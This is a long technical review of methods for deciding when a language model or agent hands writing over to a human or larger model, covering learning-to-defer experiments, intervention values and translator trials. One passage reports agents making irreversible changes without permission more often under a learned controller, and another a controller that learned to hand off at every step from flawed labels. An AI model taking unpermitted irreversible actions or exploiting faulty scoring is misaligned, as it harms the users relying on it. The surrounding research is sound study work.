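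Training this monitor resembles ordinary classification, with the possible positions as the classes. Suppose a 20-token summary allows only three options. Handing over at token 1 has a total cost of 0.9, handing over at token 11 costs 0.6, and leaving everything to the model costs 0.8. Each option's weight is the highest total cost minus its own, so the weights are 0, 0.3 and 0.1. Training with cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification, moves the monitor's probabilities for the three options towards 0, 0.75 and 0.25, so the monitor picks token 11. A consistency theorem also covers this method, as long as at least two options differ in total cost.

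This monitor chooses from the input alone, before the model has written anything. It can learn that summaries of a certain kind of article tend to go wrong halfway through, but it cannot respond to a particular mistake in a summary.

Letting the monitor hand over at more positions doesn't necessarily help either. Handing over at token 11 or token 12 gives almost the same result, so the monitor has to learn distinctions that hardly matter. Rayan and Tewari liken each position to a separate expert and cite earlier work in which adding experts helped less and less. In both of their tests, a monitor that could choose any position did worse than one restricted to a coarser set, by a larger margin for summaries.

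If the expert were a person, the one-time rule would have an advantage that these experiments don't measure. It hands over at most once, so the takeover cost would arise at most once.

### The tests on summaries and routes

In the summarising test, the language model T5-small wrote the summaries, and T5-base, a larger version of the same model, was the expert. Both were trained further on the same collection of news articles with very short summaries. The measure of quality was ROUGE-1, which counts the single words a summary shares with the reference summary. In the route test, the goal was to find the shortest tour of 50 randomly placed cities. A neural network called PointerNet began the tour, Gurobi finished it, and the loss was the percentage by which the tour was longer than one Gurobi planned alone.

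Like Gupta and colleagues, Rayan and Tewari used the area under the deferral curve to compare each monitor with random handovers. Their curves plot the remaining loss against the number of tokens handed over, so a smaller area is better. Random handovers give a straight line from the model's loss to the expert's.

The table gives the percentage by which each monitor reduced the area compared with random handovers. The numbers in brackets are standard deviations over five runs of 100 test items each.

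| Monitor | Summaries | Routes |
|---|---|---|
| Learned rule, token by token | 7.63 (0.93) | – |
| Probability threshold, token by token | 5.48 (0.97) | – |
| Entropy threshold, token by token | 5.09 (0.63) | – |
| Learned rule, one handover for the rest | 2.35 (4.03) | 11.52 (2.41) |
| Handover at the least probable token | −1.50 (2.13) | −4.44 (3.63) |
| Handover at the token with the highest entropy | −1.75 (2.38) | −5.93 (4.15) |
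| Best rule for handing over whole outputs | 0.35 (3.50) | 6.23 (2.14) |
| Ideal | 15.48 (1.50) | 100.00 (0.00) |

These figures come from the paper's first version, dated February 2025. Rayan and Tewari revised the paper in October 2025 and added a test on weather prediction. According to the revision's abstract, partial handovers balanced cost and accuracy better than whole ones in all three tasks.

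The learned token rule was the best monitor for summaries, but most of its advantage came from making a decision at every token. A simple probability threshold, applied token by token, achieved 5.48 percent, compared with 7.63 percent for the learned rule. The rules for whole outputs, including the summed, averaged and quantile scores from Gupta and colleagues' work, were no better than random. Neither was a trained monitor for whole outputs, at −0.11 percent.

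The learned rule still scored about 2 percentage points higher than the probability threshold. The difference is not large, but it is probably real because it is more than twice the standard deviation across runs. Dividing the published areas by the 20 token positions gives an estimated average ROUGE-1 score of about 28 out of 100 with random handovers, 32 with the probability threshold and 34 with the learned rule.

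The choice of expert may explain why learning added so little. T5-base is a larger version of T5-small with the same training, so the two probably make errors on many of the same tokens, and information about the expert does little to improve the monitor. A person's strengths and weaknesses probably differ much more from the model's. The learned rule could therefore have a larger advantage over a threshold when the expert is human, but these experiments cannot confirm that.

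The one-time rule's 2.35 percent for summaries is smaller than its standard deviation of 4.03, so it may be due to chance. In the route test, the same rule did nearly twice as well as the best rule for whole tours, but Rayan and Tewari call the improvement marginal and say this is because Gurobi cannot supply smaller pieces.

Learning the rule made a much bigger difference in the route test than in the summaries, because handing over where the network was most uncertain did worse than choosing at random. This is probably because the best place for a single handover depends on how much the expert can still improve the route. If the network is most uncertain about the forty-eighth city, Gurobi takes over when almost none of the route is left to plan.

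No real monitor could match the ideal figures. Rayan and Tewari define the ideal monitor as one that reaches the best possible accuracy however few tokens it hands over, but a real monitor that hands over no tokens can only be as accurate as the model alone. The learned token rule is therefore closer to the true limit for summaries than its 7.63 against the ideal 15.48 suggests.

### Adding a price for the expert

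In the token-level test, the expert charged no fee, so its only cost was its errors. (The one-time tests did include a fee, which rose with the number of tokens the expert wrote.) Without a fee, the ideal rule is to call the expert wherever it is even slightly better than the model. Rayan and Tewari raised the threshold on r to get monitors that called the expert less often.

Raising this threshold and adding a fee have different effects. With either the squared or the logistic function, the best score under the surrogate loss depends on the ratio of E[l_j] to E[c_j], whereas with a fee the decision depends on the difference between them. Suppose that at a common word the model is wrong 10 percent of the time and the expert 1 percent, while at a surname the model is wrong 90 percent of the time and the expert 30 percent. The ratios are 10 and 3, so a rising threshold stops handovers at the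 surname first, even though a handover there prevents 0.60 errors on average, compared with 0.09 at the common word.

The remedy is to include the fee in c_j before training. In the 200-token reply, a handover counts half as much as a wrong token, so the fee is 0.5 if a wrong token counts as 1. At the common word, the model's 0.10 is below the expert's 0.51, so the model continues. At the surname, the model's 0.90 is above the expert's 0.80, so the monitor hands over. Rayan and Tewari's loss allows for this fee and their theorem covers it, but they did not test it at the token level. The monitor needs retraining whenever the fee changes, for example because the person is busier in the afternoon. A designer could avoid this by training separate estimates of the two error rates and subtracting one from the other.

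The takeover cost is harder to include because it depends on who wrote the last token. In Rayan and Tewari's loss, c_j depends on the input, the prefix and the correct text, none of which shows who wrote the last token. Rayan and Tewari mention handing over continuous stretches of text as a possible extension.

### What the monitor has to know about the expert

Before training, designers have to find out how the expert performs at the training positions. This only requires running another model if the expert is T5-base, but it could be a major expense if the expert is a person. Ten thousand summaries of 20 tokens contain 200,000 positions, and at five seconds per token, a person would need about 278 hours to cover them all. Designers could ask about a sample of positions instead, or use records of past editing. Such records cost little, but they show a person's choice only where that person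 changed the model's text.

A monitor trained on too little data may often make poor decisions. According to *Learning to Defer with an Uncertain Rejector via Conformal Prediction*, which deals with handovers to human experts, a badly fitted monitor can jeopardise the whole arrangement. The paper proposes having the monitor report its uncertainty. Conformal prediction uses a set of test cases to work out how many answers a system must give for the right one to be among them at a chosen rate, such as 90 percent. Applied to a monitor, it can return "keep", "hand over" or both. When it returns both, the designer knows that the monitor has no good basis for choosing, but must still decide whether the model or the person writes.

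Co-LLM, a method from 2024 for pairing two language models, learns when to call the larger one without any labels that mark where help is needed. At each position in an ordinary training text, its monitor produces a probability g of handing over. The pair then gives the actual next token this probability:

(1 − g) × the first model's probability + g × the larger model's probability

Training adjusts the monitor to make the training text as probable as possible. Suppose the first model gives the actual token a probability of 0.02 and the larger model gives it 0.60. The combined probability is 0.078 when g is 0.1 and 0.542 when g is 0.9, so training raises g at positions like this one. If both models give the token 0.70, changing g has no effect. The monitor therefore learns where the larger model is better without labels for which model should write each token. The formula has no penalty for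 handovers, so the designer controls the number of calls after training by setting a threshold on g.

This saves the work of labelling, but it requires the larger model's probability for every token in the training text. A model computes these probabilities as it reads the text, but estimating them for a person would mean asking many people to continue the same prefix and counting their answers.

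Co-LLM and Rayan and Tewari's method both gather information about the expert during training, so while writing they need to call it only at the chosen tokens. *Faster Cascades via Speculative Decoding* (2024) introduces speculative cascades, which combine the kind of cascade that Gupta and colleagues studied, where a large model takes over the doubtful cases, with speculative decoding, where a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them together in a single run. Rayan and Tewari point out that the resulting rule compares the confidence of both models at every position, and so requires many compute-intensive calls to the expert.

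With two models, checking every token can still be worthwhile, since one run of the large model checks several tokens. A person has to read the tokens in order and cannot report a probability for each, and if they have to consider every token, the monitor saves them no work. In the 200-token reply, consulting the person at every token would cost 200 units even at 1 unit per consultation, while leaving all eight errors in place would cost only 80.

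### Each token on its own

Rayan and Tewari's loss does not account for later errors that an early correction prevents. If the expert corrects token 3 and this prevents errors at tokens 4 and 5, the loss for the decision at token 3 includes only the error at token 3.

The omission can reverse the decision. Suppose the model's next token has a 0.4 chance of being wrong, a wrong token adds 1 to the loss, and asking the expert adds 0.5. The per-token rule lets the model continue, since 0.4 is less than 0.5. But if a wrong token would always cause two more errors, the expected loss from continuing is 3 × 0.4 = 1.2, and the monitor should hand over to the expert. A monitor trained on the per-token loss would make the wrong choice even if its estimates of both parties' error rates were perfect.

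The test for a wrong token in the summaries has a similar weakness. A token counts as correct if it appears anywhere in the reference, so a summary that names the minister twice gets credit both times, and word order doesn't matter. This suits ROUGE-1, which also ignores word order, but a reader would notice repeated or misordered words.

The same objection applies to learning to defer outside text. *Learning-to-Defer for Sequential Medical Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* calls the existing methods myopic because they decide each handover separately, from immediate predictions, even when an action affects everything that comes later. Its method defers to the expert at a given step only if that is likely to lead to a better result than waiting until the next step.

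## The third view: judge a handover by its effect on the rest of the text

The third view compares the whole text with and without the handover. The comparison includes the later errors that the handover prevents or causes, which the per-token loss leaves out.

### Writing as a decision process

The usual mathematical model for this problem is a Markov decision process, a series of choices in which each choice has an immediate cost and also affects the situation, or state, at the next one. Here the state is the prefix, and the monitor's two actions are to continue or hand over. Either action adds a token to the prefix, which gives the next state.

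"Markov" means that the state contains everything relevant to predicting what happens next. This is true of a language model, which calculates its probabilities from the prefix alone. It is only approximately true of a person, who may write differently on the twentieth handover of the day than on the first.

The state can also include who wrote the last token. This makes it possible to include the takeover cost, which was hard to fit into Rayan and Tewari's loss.

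The two actions then have these expected costs:

cost of continuing = expected loss from the model's next token + expected cost of the rest of the text

cost of handing over = takeover cost (if the model wrote the last token) + per-token human cost + expected loss from the person's token + expected cost of the rest of the text

The intervention value is the first cost minus the second, and the monitor should hand over when this value is positive. If the rest of the text would cost the same whoever writes the current token, the last terms cancel and only the per-token comparison remains, so the second and third views agree.

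### Working backwards from the end

The cost of the rest of the text depends on decisions the monitor has not made yet, so backward induction starts at the end. After the last token, the remaining cost is zero, so the choice at that token only requires comparing the immediate cost of each action. The designer finds the lower-cost action for every possible prefix at that point and records its cost. Those costs then serve as the cost of the rest of the text for the token before, and so on back to the first token.

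Suppose a text has only one risky position. The model makes an error there with probability 0.3, and if it does, that token and every later one cost 1 each. Nobody can repair the text after an error. A handover at the risky position prevents the error and costs 5 in total.

Working backwards from the last token, we find that a spoiled text adds a penalty of 1 for each remaining token. A sound text past the risky position adds no further penalty. With n tokens remaining at the risky position, including the risky one, continuing adds an average penalty of 0.3 × n, while handing over adds 5.

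| Tokens remaining | Expected cost of continuing | Cost of handing over | One-step rule | Forward-looking rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 5 | Continue | Continue |
| 10 | 3.0 | 5 | Continue | Continue |
| 16 | 4.8 | 5 | Continue | Continue |
| 17 | 5.1 | 5 | Continue | Hand over |
| 100 | 30.0 | 5 | Continue | Hand over |

The one-step rule never hands over, because it compares 0.3 with 5 wherever the risky position falls. The forward-looking rule hands over when at least 17 tokens remain. A confidence score would be the same in every row.

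The assumption about repairs matters because the value of handing over now depends on what the monitor and the person can do later. If the monitor could spot an error as soon as it happened and the person could fix the text at a cost of 5, an error would cost at most 1 + 5 = 6. The expected cost of continuing would then never exceed 0.3 × 6 = 1.8, and the monitor should always wait.

Backward induction is exact, but it needs a cost for every state. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives 125 trillion prefixes of three tokens. A text monitor therefore has to estimate the two costs from examples, and most of the research is about how to estimate them.

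### Switching between a human driver and a machine

The simulated driving task whose costs the first section described is small enough for backward induction, which Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues apply to it. Their state includes who was driving at the previous step, so the same traffic can lead to different decisions. For example, it may be worth leaving a human in control for one more step in traffic where it would not be worth calling one in.

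The costs of human control and of switching are separate, so a designer who wants a person to work in a few long stretches can raise only the switching cost.

Over many short journeys, the monitor learns how well each driver drives by counting what the driver did in each situation and what happened next. Before each journey, it works out the ranges of probabilities compatible with those counts and runs the backward calculation with the most favourable values. Using favourable values leads it to try drivers in situations where it has little data, and the ranges shrink as the counts grow.

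The paper's main theorem limits the regret, the total extra cost compared with the best possible switching rule for the same two drivers. The limit holds with high probability and grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps. Four times as many steps would double the limit on the total and halve the limit on the average per step. In the long run, the monitor therefore does about as well per step as a rule designed with full knowledge of both drivers.

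However, the theorem guarantees little about the early journeys. Its limit also grows in proportion to the number of states. The driving task has about 1,875 states, and for the 200,000 steps of the main test, the larger term of the formula is about 14.5 million before constants and logarithms. The total penalty for driving into another car at every step would be only 2 million. For text, where the states are prefixes, the theorem gives no useful guarantee.

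In the simulation, the method did much better than the theorem guarantees. The machine had learned to drive on empty roads, and the "human" was a program that misjudged the penalty for each lane by a random amount. The monitor learned to use the machine in light traffic and switch to the simulated human in heavy traffic. The method did about as well as a standard learning algorithm with one pair of drivers, and clearly better with ten different simulated humans, because it could learn about the road once for all ten. A writing tool could perhaps do something similar by learning the model's behaviour from all its users together and each user's behaviour separately.

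Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues assume that drivers behave the same however often control switches, and acknowledge that for people this is often untrue.

### Failure probability and intervention value

Among work on language models, *Calibration Is Not Control* compares the first and third views most directly. Zhang and colleagues study agents, which are language models that carry out a task in steps. Each step is an action, such as opening a drawer, and the prefix is the record of actions and results so far. The monitor can hand over, quit or let the agent continue.

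Failure probability is the chance that the agent fails if it continues. Intervention value also depends on what would happen after a handover. (The paper calls this quantity the "advantage" and uses "intervention value" for only the expected result of handing over.) Because failure probability leaves out what happens after a handover, even a perfectly accurate estimate of it can lead to a bad decision.

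Suppose the agent will fail with probability 0.82 from either of two prefixes, A and B. The helper would certainly succeed from A and certainly fail from B. Success is worth 1, failure −1 and quitting 0, and a handover subtracts 0.05. Continuing is worth 0.18 − 0.82 = −0.64 at both prefixes. Handing over is worth 0.95 at A and −1.05 at B, so the monitor should hand over at A and quit at B. If the two kinds of prefix are equally common, the average value of this policy is 0.475. A monitor given only the failure score has to treat both prefixes alike, so its best option is to quit at both, which is worth 0.

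Recalibrating the score can't help. Recalibration changes the scores but normally keeps their order, so a threshold can pick out only the same groups of prefixes as before. Zhang and colleagues confirmed this with a badly calibrated confidence score. A standard correction reduced its average calibration error from 0.463 to 0.006, but the quality of decisions based on it did not change.

To measure the loss, they needed to know what each action would have led to from the same prefix. They used ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, because it allows exact replays. They ran small agents with 7 or 8 billion parameters, returned to chosen prefixes and tried every action from each one. Handovers went to ALFWorld's own expert planner instead of a person. The planner is a program that finishes the task if it can find a plan within the step limit.

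They then trained monitors that differed only in the label they learned to predict. Regret here is the gap between the result of the monitor's choice at a prefix and the result of the best action there, with success scored as 1 and failure as −1.

| Training label | Regret, main test | Regret, prefixes spread through the task |
|---|---|---|
| Whether continuing fails | 0.513 | 0.295 |
| Result of continuing | 0.451 | 0.245 |
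| Whether the handover succeeds | 0.124 | 0.081 |
| Result of handover minus result of continuing | 0.152 | 0.148 |
| Result of the handover | 0.094 | 0.098 |
| Both results, predicted separately | 0.069 | 0.095 |

Every label that included the planner's result removed about half or more of the regret, and at least 70 percent in the main test. The intervention value itself, the difference between the two results, was not the best label because it can't show when both results are bad and the agent should quit.

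The gap arises mainly because a high failure score doesn't separate prefixes where handing over is best from those where quitting is best. Where the learned score was above 0.7, handing over was best at 46 percent of prefixes and quitting at 48 percent, and the two kinds were mixed all along the scale. This limits how far the result applies to writing. Confusing a handover with quitting is a serious error in this test, but a writing tool usually can't abandon the text. If it can only continue or hand over, an unnecessary handover wastes very little at the paper's penalty of 0.05, but more if the helper is a person who needs substantial effort to take over.

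The table also bears more on the first view than on the second. Most of the improvement comes from "whether the handover succeeds", which is the expert's accuracy, and learning to defer already takes that into account. All the labels, including the failure label, are based on what happens by the end of the task. The experiment shows that a monitor needs information about the helper, but it doesn't test whether looking further ahead is better than looking one step ahead.

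Zhang and colleagues also ran the monitors live on 300 new tasks, with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 as the helper. The monitor with a failure threshold handed over in 48 percent of tasks, and 37 percent succeeded. The monitor trained on the results of each action handed over in 35 percent, and 45 percent succeeded. Handing over every task gave a success rate of 40 percent. With all costs included, the better monitor scored only 0.020, against −0.010 for a policy of quitting every task at the first decision. The paper gives no margin of error for that difference and doesn't separate the effect of better handovers from the effect of better quitting.

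The size of the benefit also depended on the helper. In two question-answering tests, where the "handover" only meant having the same model check its answer, regret fell by 0.029 and 0.019, and the second drop could be due to chance.

An intervention can also do harm. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) used a second model to predict when an agent would fail. The second model was very accurate, rating a random failed run as riskier than a random successful one 94 percent of the time. When it predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning, and the same agent kept writing. On one set of questions, these interventions reduced the success rate of an agent based on MiniMax-M2.1 from 64 percent to between 34.7 and 38.5 percent, while another agent's success rate stayed level at best.

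Vasudev and colleagues explain this with three rates. Let p be the share of tasks that fail without intervention, r the share of those failures that intervention rescues, and d the share of successes that it ruins. Then:

change in success rate = p × r − (1 − p) × d

Intervention helps only if p, the share of tasks that would fail without it, is greater than d / (r + d). Here r is the share of those failures that intervention turns into successes, and d is the share of would-be successes that it turns into failures. In ALFWorld, r was about 12 percent and d about 56 percent, so p had to be above about 82 percent. It was about 89 percent, and success in the full test rose by up to 2.8 percentage points. A person who takes over may do less damage than an automatic warning, but d is unlikely to be zero, since the model has to continue from whatever the person writes.

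### Looking ahead token by token

*CITER* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests looking ahead more directly, and does so token by token. It is one of the five model-switching methods in Fu and colleagues' software. The state is the question plus the answer so far, and the two actions are taking the next token from a small model (Qwen2 with 1.5 billion parameters) or from a large one (72 billion), which stands in for the person. The value of each action depends on whether the final answer is right and on how much computing is used to produce it.

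Such values are hard to put on a numerical scale, so CITER learns from preferences between the two models. It treats the chance that the small model is the better choice as a function of the difference in value:

chance that the small model is preferable = 1 / (1 + e^(−(value of small − value of large)))

Equal values give 0.5, and an advantage of 1 for the small model gives 0.73. During training, CITER labels each position in a reference answer. If the small model's next token matches the reference, the label is "small". If only the large model's token matches, the label is "large". If neither matches, CITER adds the small model's token, has the two models finish the answer under the current monitor and checks the result. A correct answer gives the label "small" and a wrong one gives "large". The monitor then trains on these labels. The process repeats using the improved monitor to complete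 the answers, and two rounds were enough.

To test the effect of looking ahead, Zheng and colleagues removed the final step and chose the small model whenever neither model's token matched the reference. The full method reached the same accuracy with up to 42 percent less computation, or up to 23 percent higher accuracy with the same amount. These are the largest differences across five sets of questions, but the full method was better on all five. This is good evidence for looking ahead, particularly since the two versions differ only at the minority of positions where neither token matches.

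However, CITER only partly compares the two actions. When the small model's token leads to a wrong answer, CITER assumes without checking that the large model's token would have led to a right one. The label at those positions is therefore a failure label, with the weakness that Zhang and colleagues describe. If the large model couldn't have corrected the answer either, CITER learns to call it unnecessarily. With two models this wastes some computing, but a person in the large model's place would have to stop and read the text.

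All five tests also have a final answer that a program can check. A letter or a summary has no such answer, so a judge has to assess the "value of the rest of the text".

### When one handover follows another

The value of a handover depends on everything that comes after it, so it changes if the monitor will intervene again later. Chess offers a clear example of this problem with the roles reversed. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues, 2026) studies a program that occasionally overrides a human player's move.

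The strongest move may be unhelpful if it leads to a position that only a strong player can handle. Their program instead chooses the move that gives this player the best chance after taking back control. Similarly, in a short handover in writing, an expert's excellent word can start a sentence that the model can't finish, so the person should ideally choose a word that the model can build on.

The calculation assumes that the human plays every later move unaided, so it is exact if the program may intervene only once and approximate if it may intervene more often. Narayanan and colleagues argue that the error is small when interventions are rare, and report that in simulations their method beat the alternatives even when the program could override up to half the moves.

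A limit on the number of interventions also changes when to use them. Suppose a monitor has one handover left. Using it now would save 3, but there is an even chance of a later position where it would save 8. Waiting is worth 4 on average, so the monitor should wait even though the intervention value is already positive. Mathematicians call this an optimal stopping problem.

Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026) show in *Agents' Last Doubt* how badly repeated interventions can go. They used ToolSandbox, a simulation where an agent uses tools to help a simulated user. At 1,036 decision points, they tried each permitted type of action. The types were asking the user, looking something up, making a reversible change and making an irreversible one. The chosen type applied for one turn, and the agent then continued as usual. They used the resulting 3,115 outcomes to train a controller that picks the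 type of action with the best predicted result.

The paper acknowledges that these labels describe one intervention followed by the agent's normal behaviour, so they don't directly measure the effect of repeated interventions. In use, the controller intervened repeatedly. Without restrictions, it overrode the agent at 93 percent of decision points, and the overall score fell by 0.0707.

The remedy was a stopping rule. If the controller proposes the same type of action three times in a row, it doesn't carry out the third proposal, and the agent finishes the task alone. With this rule, the controller intervened at 23 percent of decision points and the score rose by 0.0344. Two runs of the unchanged agent differed in score by only 0.0068.

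The learned values may have contributed little to the improvement, because Liu and colleagues could not show that the trained controller did better than a fixed schedule of actions with a similar number of interventions. On unfamiliar tasks, allowing five identical proposals instead of three turned a gain of 0.0225 into a loss of 0.0072. Critical errors, meaning irreversible changes without the necessary permission, were more common with the controller in every test for which the paper gives figures.

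The results are also weak evidence about handing over to people, because the controller asked the simulated user at only 0.36 percent of decision points. In 24 pairs of situations designed so that asking was right in one and looking something up was right in the other, it preferred looking something up every time.

### The cost of estimating the values

The main practical objection to the third view is that intervention values take a lot of work to estimate, because the monitor needs an average over many continuations. Suppose a text succeeds 60 percent of the time if the model continues and 70 percent of the time if a person takes over. Establishing that difference at one prefix with a margin of two standard errors takes about 180 continuations of each kind. The model can produce its 180 easily. If a person needs five minutes to finish the text, the other 180 take 15 hours, and they would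 have to come from many different people, since anyone who sees the same prefix twice remembers it.

One reply is that the monitor doesn't need a precise value at each prefix, because it learns from many prefixes at once and random errors in single outcomes partly cancel. Zhang and colleagues used one continuation per action, then checked 72 ALFWorld prefixes by repeating each action five times. The best action changed at only 3. But when Liu and colleagues repeated their labelling, the best action changed at 345 of 725 decision points. This is probably because the planner in ALFWorld finishes the task, while an intervention in ToolSandbox lasts one turn and the agent can undo its effect. If so, labels for single-token handovers would be noisy too, because one token often makes little difference to the finished text.

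Another reply is to complete fewer continuations. CITER needs them only where neither model matches the reference, which is 10 to 20 percent of tokens. Zhang and colleagues selected the prefixes and actions where their predictions were most uncertain. In a separate test with GPT-5.4 as one of the helpers, 120 of 480 extra continuations preserved 92 percent of the improvement, and 48 preserved 76 percent. At five minutes each, a person could produce 120 continuations in ten hours, which many organisations could afford. They are needed only during development, since the finished monitor doesn't try out continuations.

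Cutting continuations short is riskier. In a second simulation, Liu and colleagues stopped each one after a fixed number of turns. The simulation's scoring program gave zero to any task that had not ended properly, and a handoff was the only action that ended the task by itself. The controller therefore learned to hand off at every decision, and did so at all 6,771 in the test. Liu and colleagues rightly treat this as a fault in the labels, but anyone who saves money by scoring half-finished texts could make a similar mistake.

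Existing records might replace some of the human work. Narayanan and colleagues trained a model on 256 million positions from online chess games to predict the moves and results of players at each skill level. In a test with 20 human players and 600 games, interventions based on the model significantly improved the results of weak and average players. For strong players, they did as well as advice from a top chess program. This shows that a program can learn from ordinary records how well people are likely to do from a given position, without anyone staging interventions. Writing has no comparable collection because most texts, unlike chess games, have no recorded result.

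The scarcity of human continuations also matters less if handovers are short. If the person writes one token and the model then resumes, the designer can estimate the value from one human token and as many model continuations as they can run. The 15 hours in the example apply only when the person finishes the text. A short handover therefore takes much less human time to evaluate, even though its smaller effect is harder to detect.

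Before estimating any values, a designer can run a small trial to see whether intervening helps at all. Vasudev and colleagues recommend comparing the system with and without intervention on 50 tasks and calculating p, r and d. In their tests, this method correctly predicted whether intervention would help or hurt. But at a success rate of about 11 percent, as in their ALFWorld trial, the estimate of how often intervention ruins a success depends on only five or six successes in each run of 50 tasks.

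## What a handover costs the person

All three views need a figure for the person's effort. The 200-token reply used invented figures of 1 for each token the person writes and 4 for each handover, and most of the experiments so far used a program instead of a person. No one seems to have published timings of people taking over a half-written text from a language model. The closest evidence comes from translators who used predictive text, editors who corrected sentences and people who returned to an interrupted conversation. It allows a rough estimate of how the effort of taking over compares with the effort of writing each token.

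### The TransType trial

The TransType project built a translation tool that worked like predictive text on a phone. As a translator typed a French version of an English sentence, the tool displayed a short menu of completions for the word or phrase after each character. The translator could accept one with a special command or keep typing. On text similar to its training data, the tool could predict more than 70 percent of the characters in a translation.

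Nine skilled translators tried it for about half an hour each. They produced text 17 percent more slowly on average, so the same passage took them about 20 percent longer.

In *User-Friendly Text Prediction for Translators*, Foster, Langlais and Lapalme (2002) attribute the translators' lost time to reading proposals and to poor choices about which to accept. Reading a proposal took time even when it was wrong or too short to be worth accepting. The translators also accepted some incorrect proposals, which they then had to fix, and missed some correct ones, many of which they had simply ignored. Foster and colleagues find this understandable, since people stop reading the menu once they learn that it seldom helps.

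### Weighing a proposal before showing it

Their remedy was to show a proposal only if it was likely to save the translator time. They measured everything in keystrokes and converted reading time at 304 milliseconds per keystroke, the translators' speed when they were typing quickly with no proposals on the screen. The calculation has three lines:

benefit if accepted = correct characters − keystrokes to accept and correct − reading cost

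benefit if rejected = −reading cost

expected benefit = chance of acceptance × benefit if accepted + chance of rejection × benefit if rejected

In one example, the English sentence is "Let us return to serious matters." The translator has typed "On va r" and intends to continue with "evenir aux choses sérieuses". The tool can propose "evenir à". Its first seven characters, including the space, are correct, but the eighth is wrong. Accepting the proposal saves 7 keystrokes but takes 2, one to accept and one to delete the "à". Reading the proposal takes the equivalent of another 4.2, which leaves a benefit of 7 − 2 − 4.2 = 0.8 keystrokes. Rejecting it loses 0.2 keystrokes. Translators accept a proposal like this about a quarter of the time, so the expected benefit is 0.25 × 0.8 − 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.05 keystrokes.

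The proposal is therefore barely worth showing, and the tool should hide it if the chance of acceptance falls below 0.2. Even if all eight characters had been correct, accepting it would have saved only 8 − 1 − 4.2 = 2.8 keystrokes, because reading it would have used up more than half of the typing time saved.

Foster and colleagues estimated reading time from the trial, using the average time between a proposal appearing and the translator's next action. They excluded times over five seconds, assuming the translator had been distracted. By this estimate, reading an accepted proposal of this length takes about 1.3 seconds, equivalent to 4.2 keystrokes. The figure for a rejected proposal is only 0.06 seconds, or 0.2 keystrokes, because the average includes many proposals that nobody read.

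They also found that translators accepted a proposal more often when its correct characters outnumbered the wrong ones by more, and rarely accepted one with more wrong characters than correct ones. In the example, the correct characters outnumber the wrong ones by 7 − 1 = 6, yet the translator would still turn the proposal down three times out of four.

The number of correct characters is unknown in advance, so the tool averages the benefit over the possibilities, weighted by the translation model's probabilities. It does this for the most likely proposal of each length up to five words, then shows the one with the highest expected benefit, or nothing if no proposal has a positive expected benefit. This resembles the intervention value with the roles reversed, since here the machine would take over from the person.

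### What reading cost in simulation

Foster and colleagues tested the method on about 100,000 words of Canadian parliamentary debates with three kinds of simulated translator, called "superman", "rational" and "real". The superman translator reads instantly and accepts only proposals that help. The rational translator also accepts only proposals that help, but reads at normal speed. The real translator reads and chooses like the translators in the trial. The table shows the percentage of effort saved, measured in keystrokes and including reading time where it applies.

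| Simulated translator | 1-word limit | 3-word limit | 5-word limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superman | 48.6 | 51.8 | 50.9 |
| Rational | 11.7 | 17.2 | 16.1 |
| Real | 5.3 | 10.7 | 9.7 |
| Real, with a proposal of fixed length every time | −8.5 | −3.6 | −20.8 |

When proposals are limited to three words, normal reading speed reduces the saving from 51.8 to 17.2 percent, and imperfect choices reduce it further to 10.7 percent. The last row shows that the same translation model slows the translator down at every length if the translator's time is ignored. The selective method saved up to 12.6 percent after a correction for its poorer probability estimates on longer proposals.

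The simulation favours the tool because the simulated translator matches the tool's assumptions exactly. Foster and colleagues argue that their estimates were cautious enough to make the result a realistic lower bound. However, the original TransType tool made the work only 11.5 percent longer in their simulation, but about 20 percent longer in the trial with real translators. They point out that some of the trial's texts came from a different field, which would have made the proposals worse. Still, the one available comparison with real people suggests that the simulation was too optimistic.

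The net figures, −17 and +10 percent, don't apply directly to handovers, because the TransType translators were the main writers and were compared with people typing everything. In a handover the model is the main writer, so the relevant comparison is with leaving its text alone. The reading time applies better, but it is probably too low. The translators had typed the prefix and only had to read a few new characters, while a person who takes over from a model may never have seen the prefix. They also can't ignore a request as easily as the translators ignored a menu, because the text stops until somebody answers.

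### The TransType2 trials

The follow-up project, TransType2, ran from 2002 to 2005 and gave translators more than half an hour to get used to the tool. In *TransType2*, Macklovitch describes five rounds of trials at translation agencies in Madrid and Ottawa. In the last two rounds, six professionals translated printer and copier manuals in their own offices, in half-day sessions over about two weeks. The software recorded their speed. For comparison, they also translated a text in the same editor with the proposals switched off.

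In the fourth round, five of the six translators were faster with proposals, and the average gain was 32 percent. An independent reviser found no more errors in the aided text than in the unaided text. The researchers then discovered that 41 percent of the test sentences appeared word for word in the system's training texts. On the other sentences, the gain was 20 percent.

For the fifth round, the researchers removed the overlapping sentences and added a second unaided session near the end, in case the translators had improved with practice. The average speeds were 928 words an hour in the first unaided session, 996 with proposals and 1,346 in the second unaided session. None of the five translators who completed both unaided sessions was faster with proposals than their own average across those two sessions. But the second unaided text was unusually easy, because its sentences were shorter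 and 27 percent of them appeared more than once in the text.

Macklovitch puts the real gain at 15 to 20 percent on text without repetition, but warns that six translators are too few for a firm estimate. That seems generous, because the gain in the fourth round was measured against a single unaided session near the start, before the translators had much practice. The results are compatible with anything from no gain to about 20 percent. Even no gain would be better than the original 17 percent loss, but the tool, the texts and the amount of practice had all changed, so the trials can't show which change helped.

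The translators said they preferred one proposal for the whole sentence to several shorter alternatives, because reading the alternatives took too long. A monitor that listed the model's five best candidates for a doubtful token might therefore increase the time a takeover requires instead of reducing it.

The users' main complaint was that the system kept repeating mistakes they had already corrected. Macklovitch reports that they didn't want to use the tool unless this changed, even though he believed it made them faster. Measuring only the time a handover takes would miss this frustration. If a model makes the same mistake with a customer's name four times and hands over each time, the fourth handover may annoy the person most, even if it takes the least time.

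### Waiting for the machine, and for the person

Interactive tools also need to respond quickly. Navarro and Casacuberta set a limit of about 100 milliseconds for interactive translation, roughly a third of the time between two keystrokes in the TransType trial. *TransType*, a shorter companion paper by Foster, Langlais and Lapalme, reports an average of less than 20 milliseconds per proposal and no delay that users could notice. The longer paper reports maximum times of over half a second for proposals of three or more words, but describes these as very rare.

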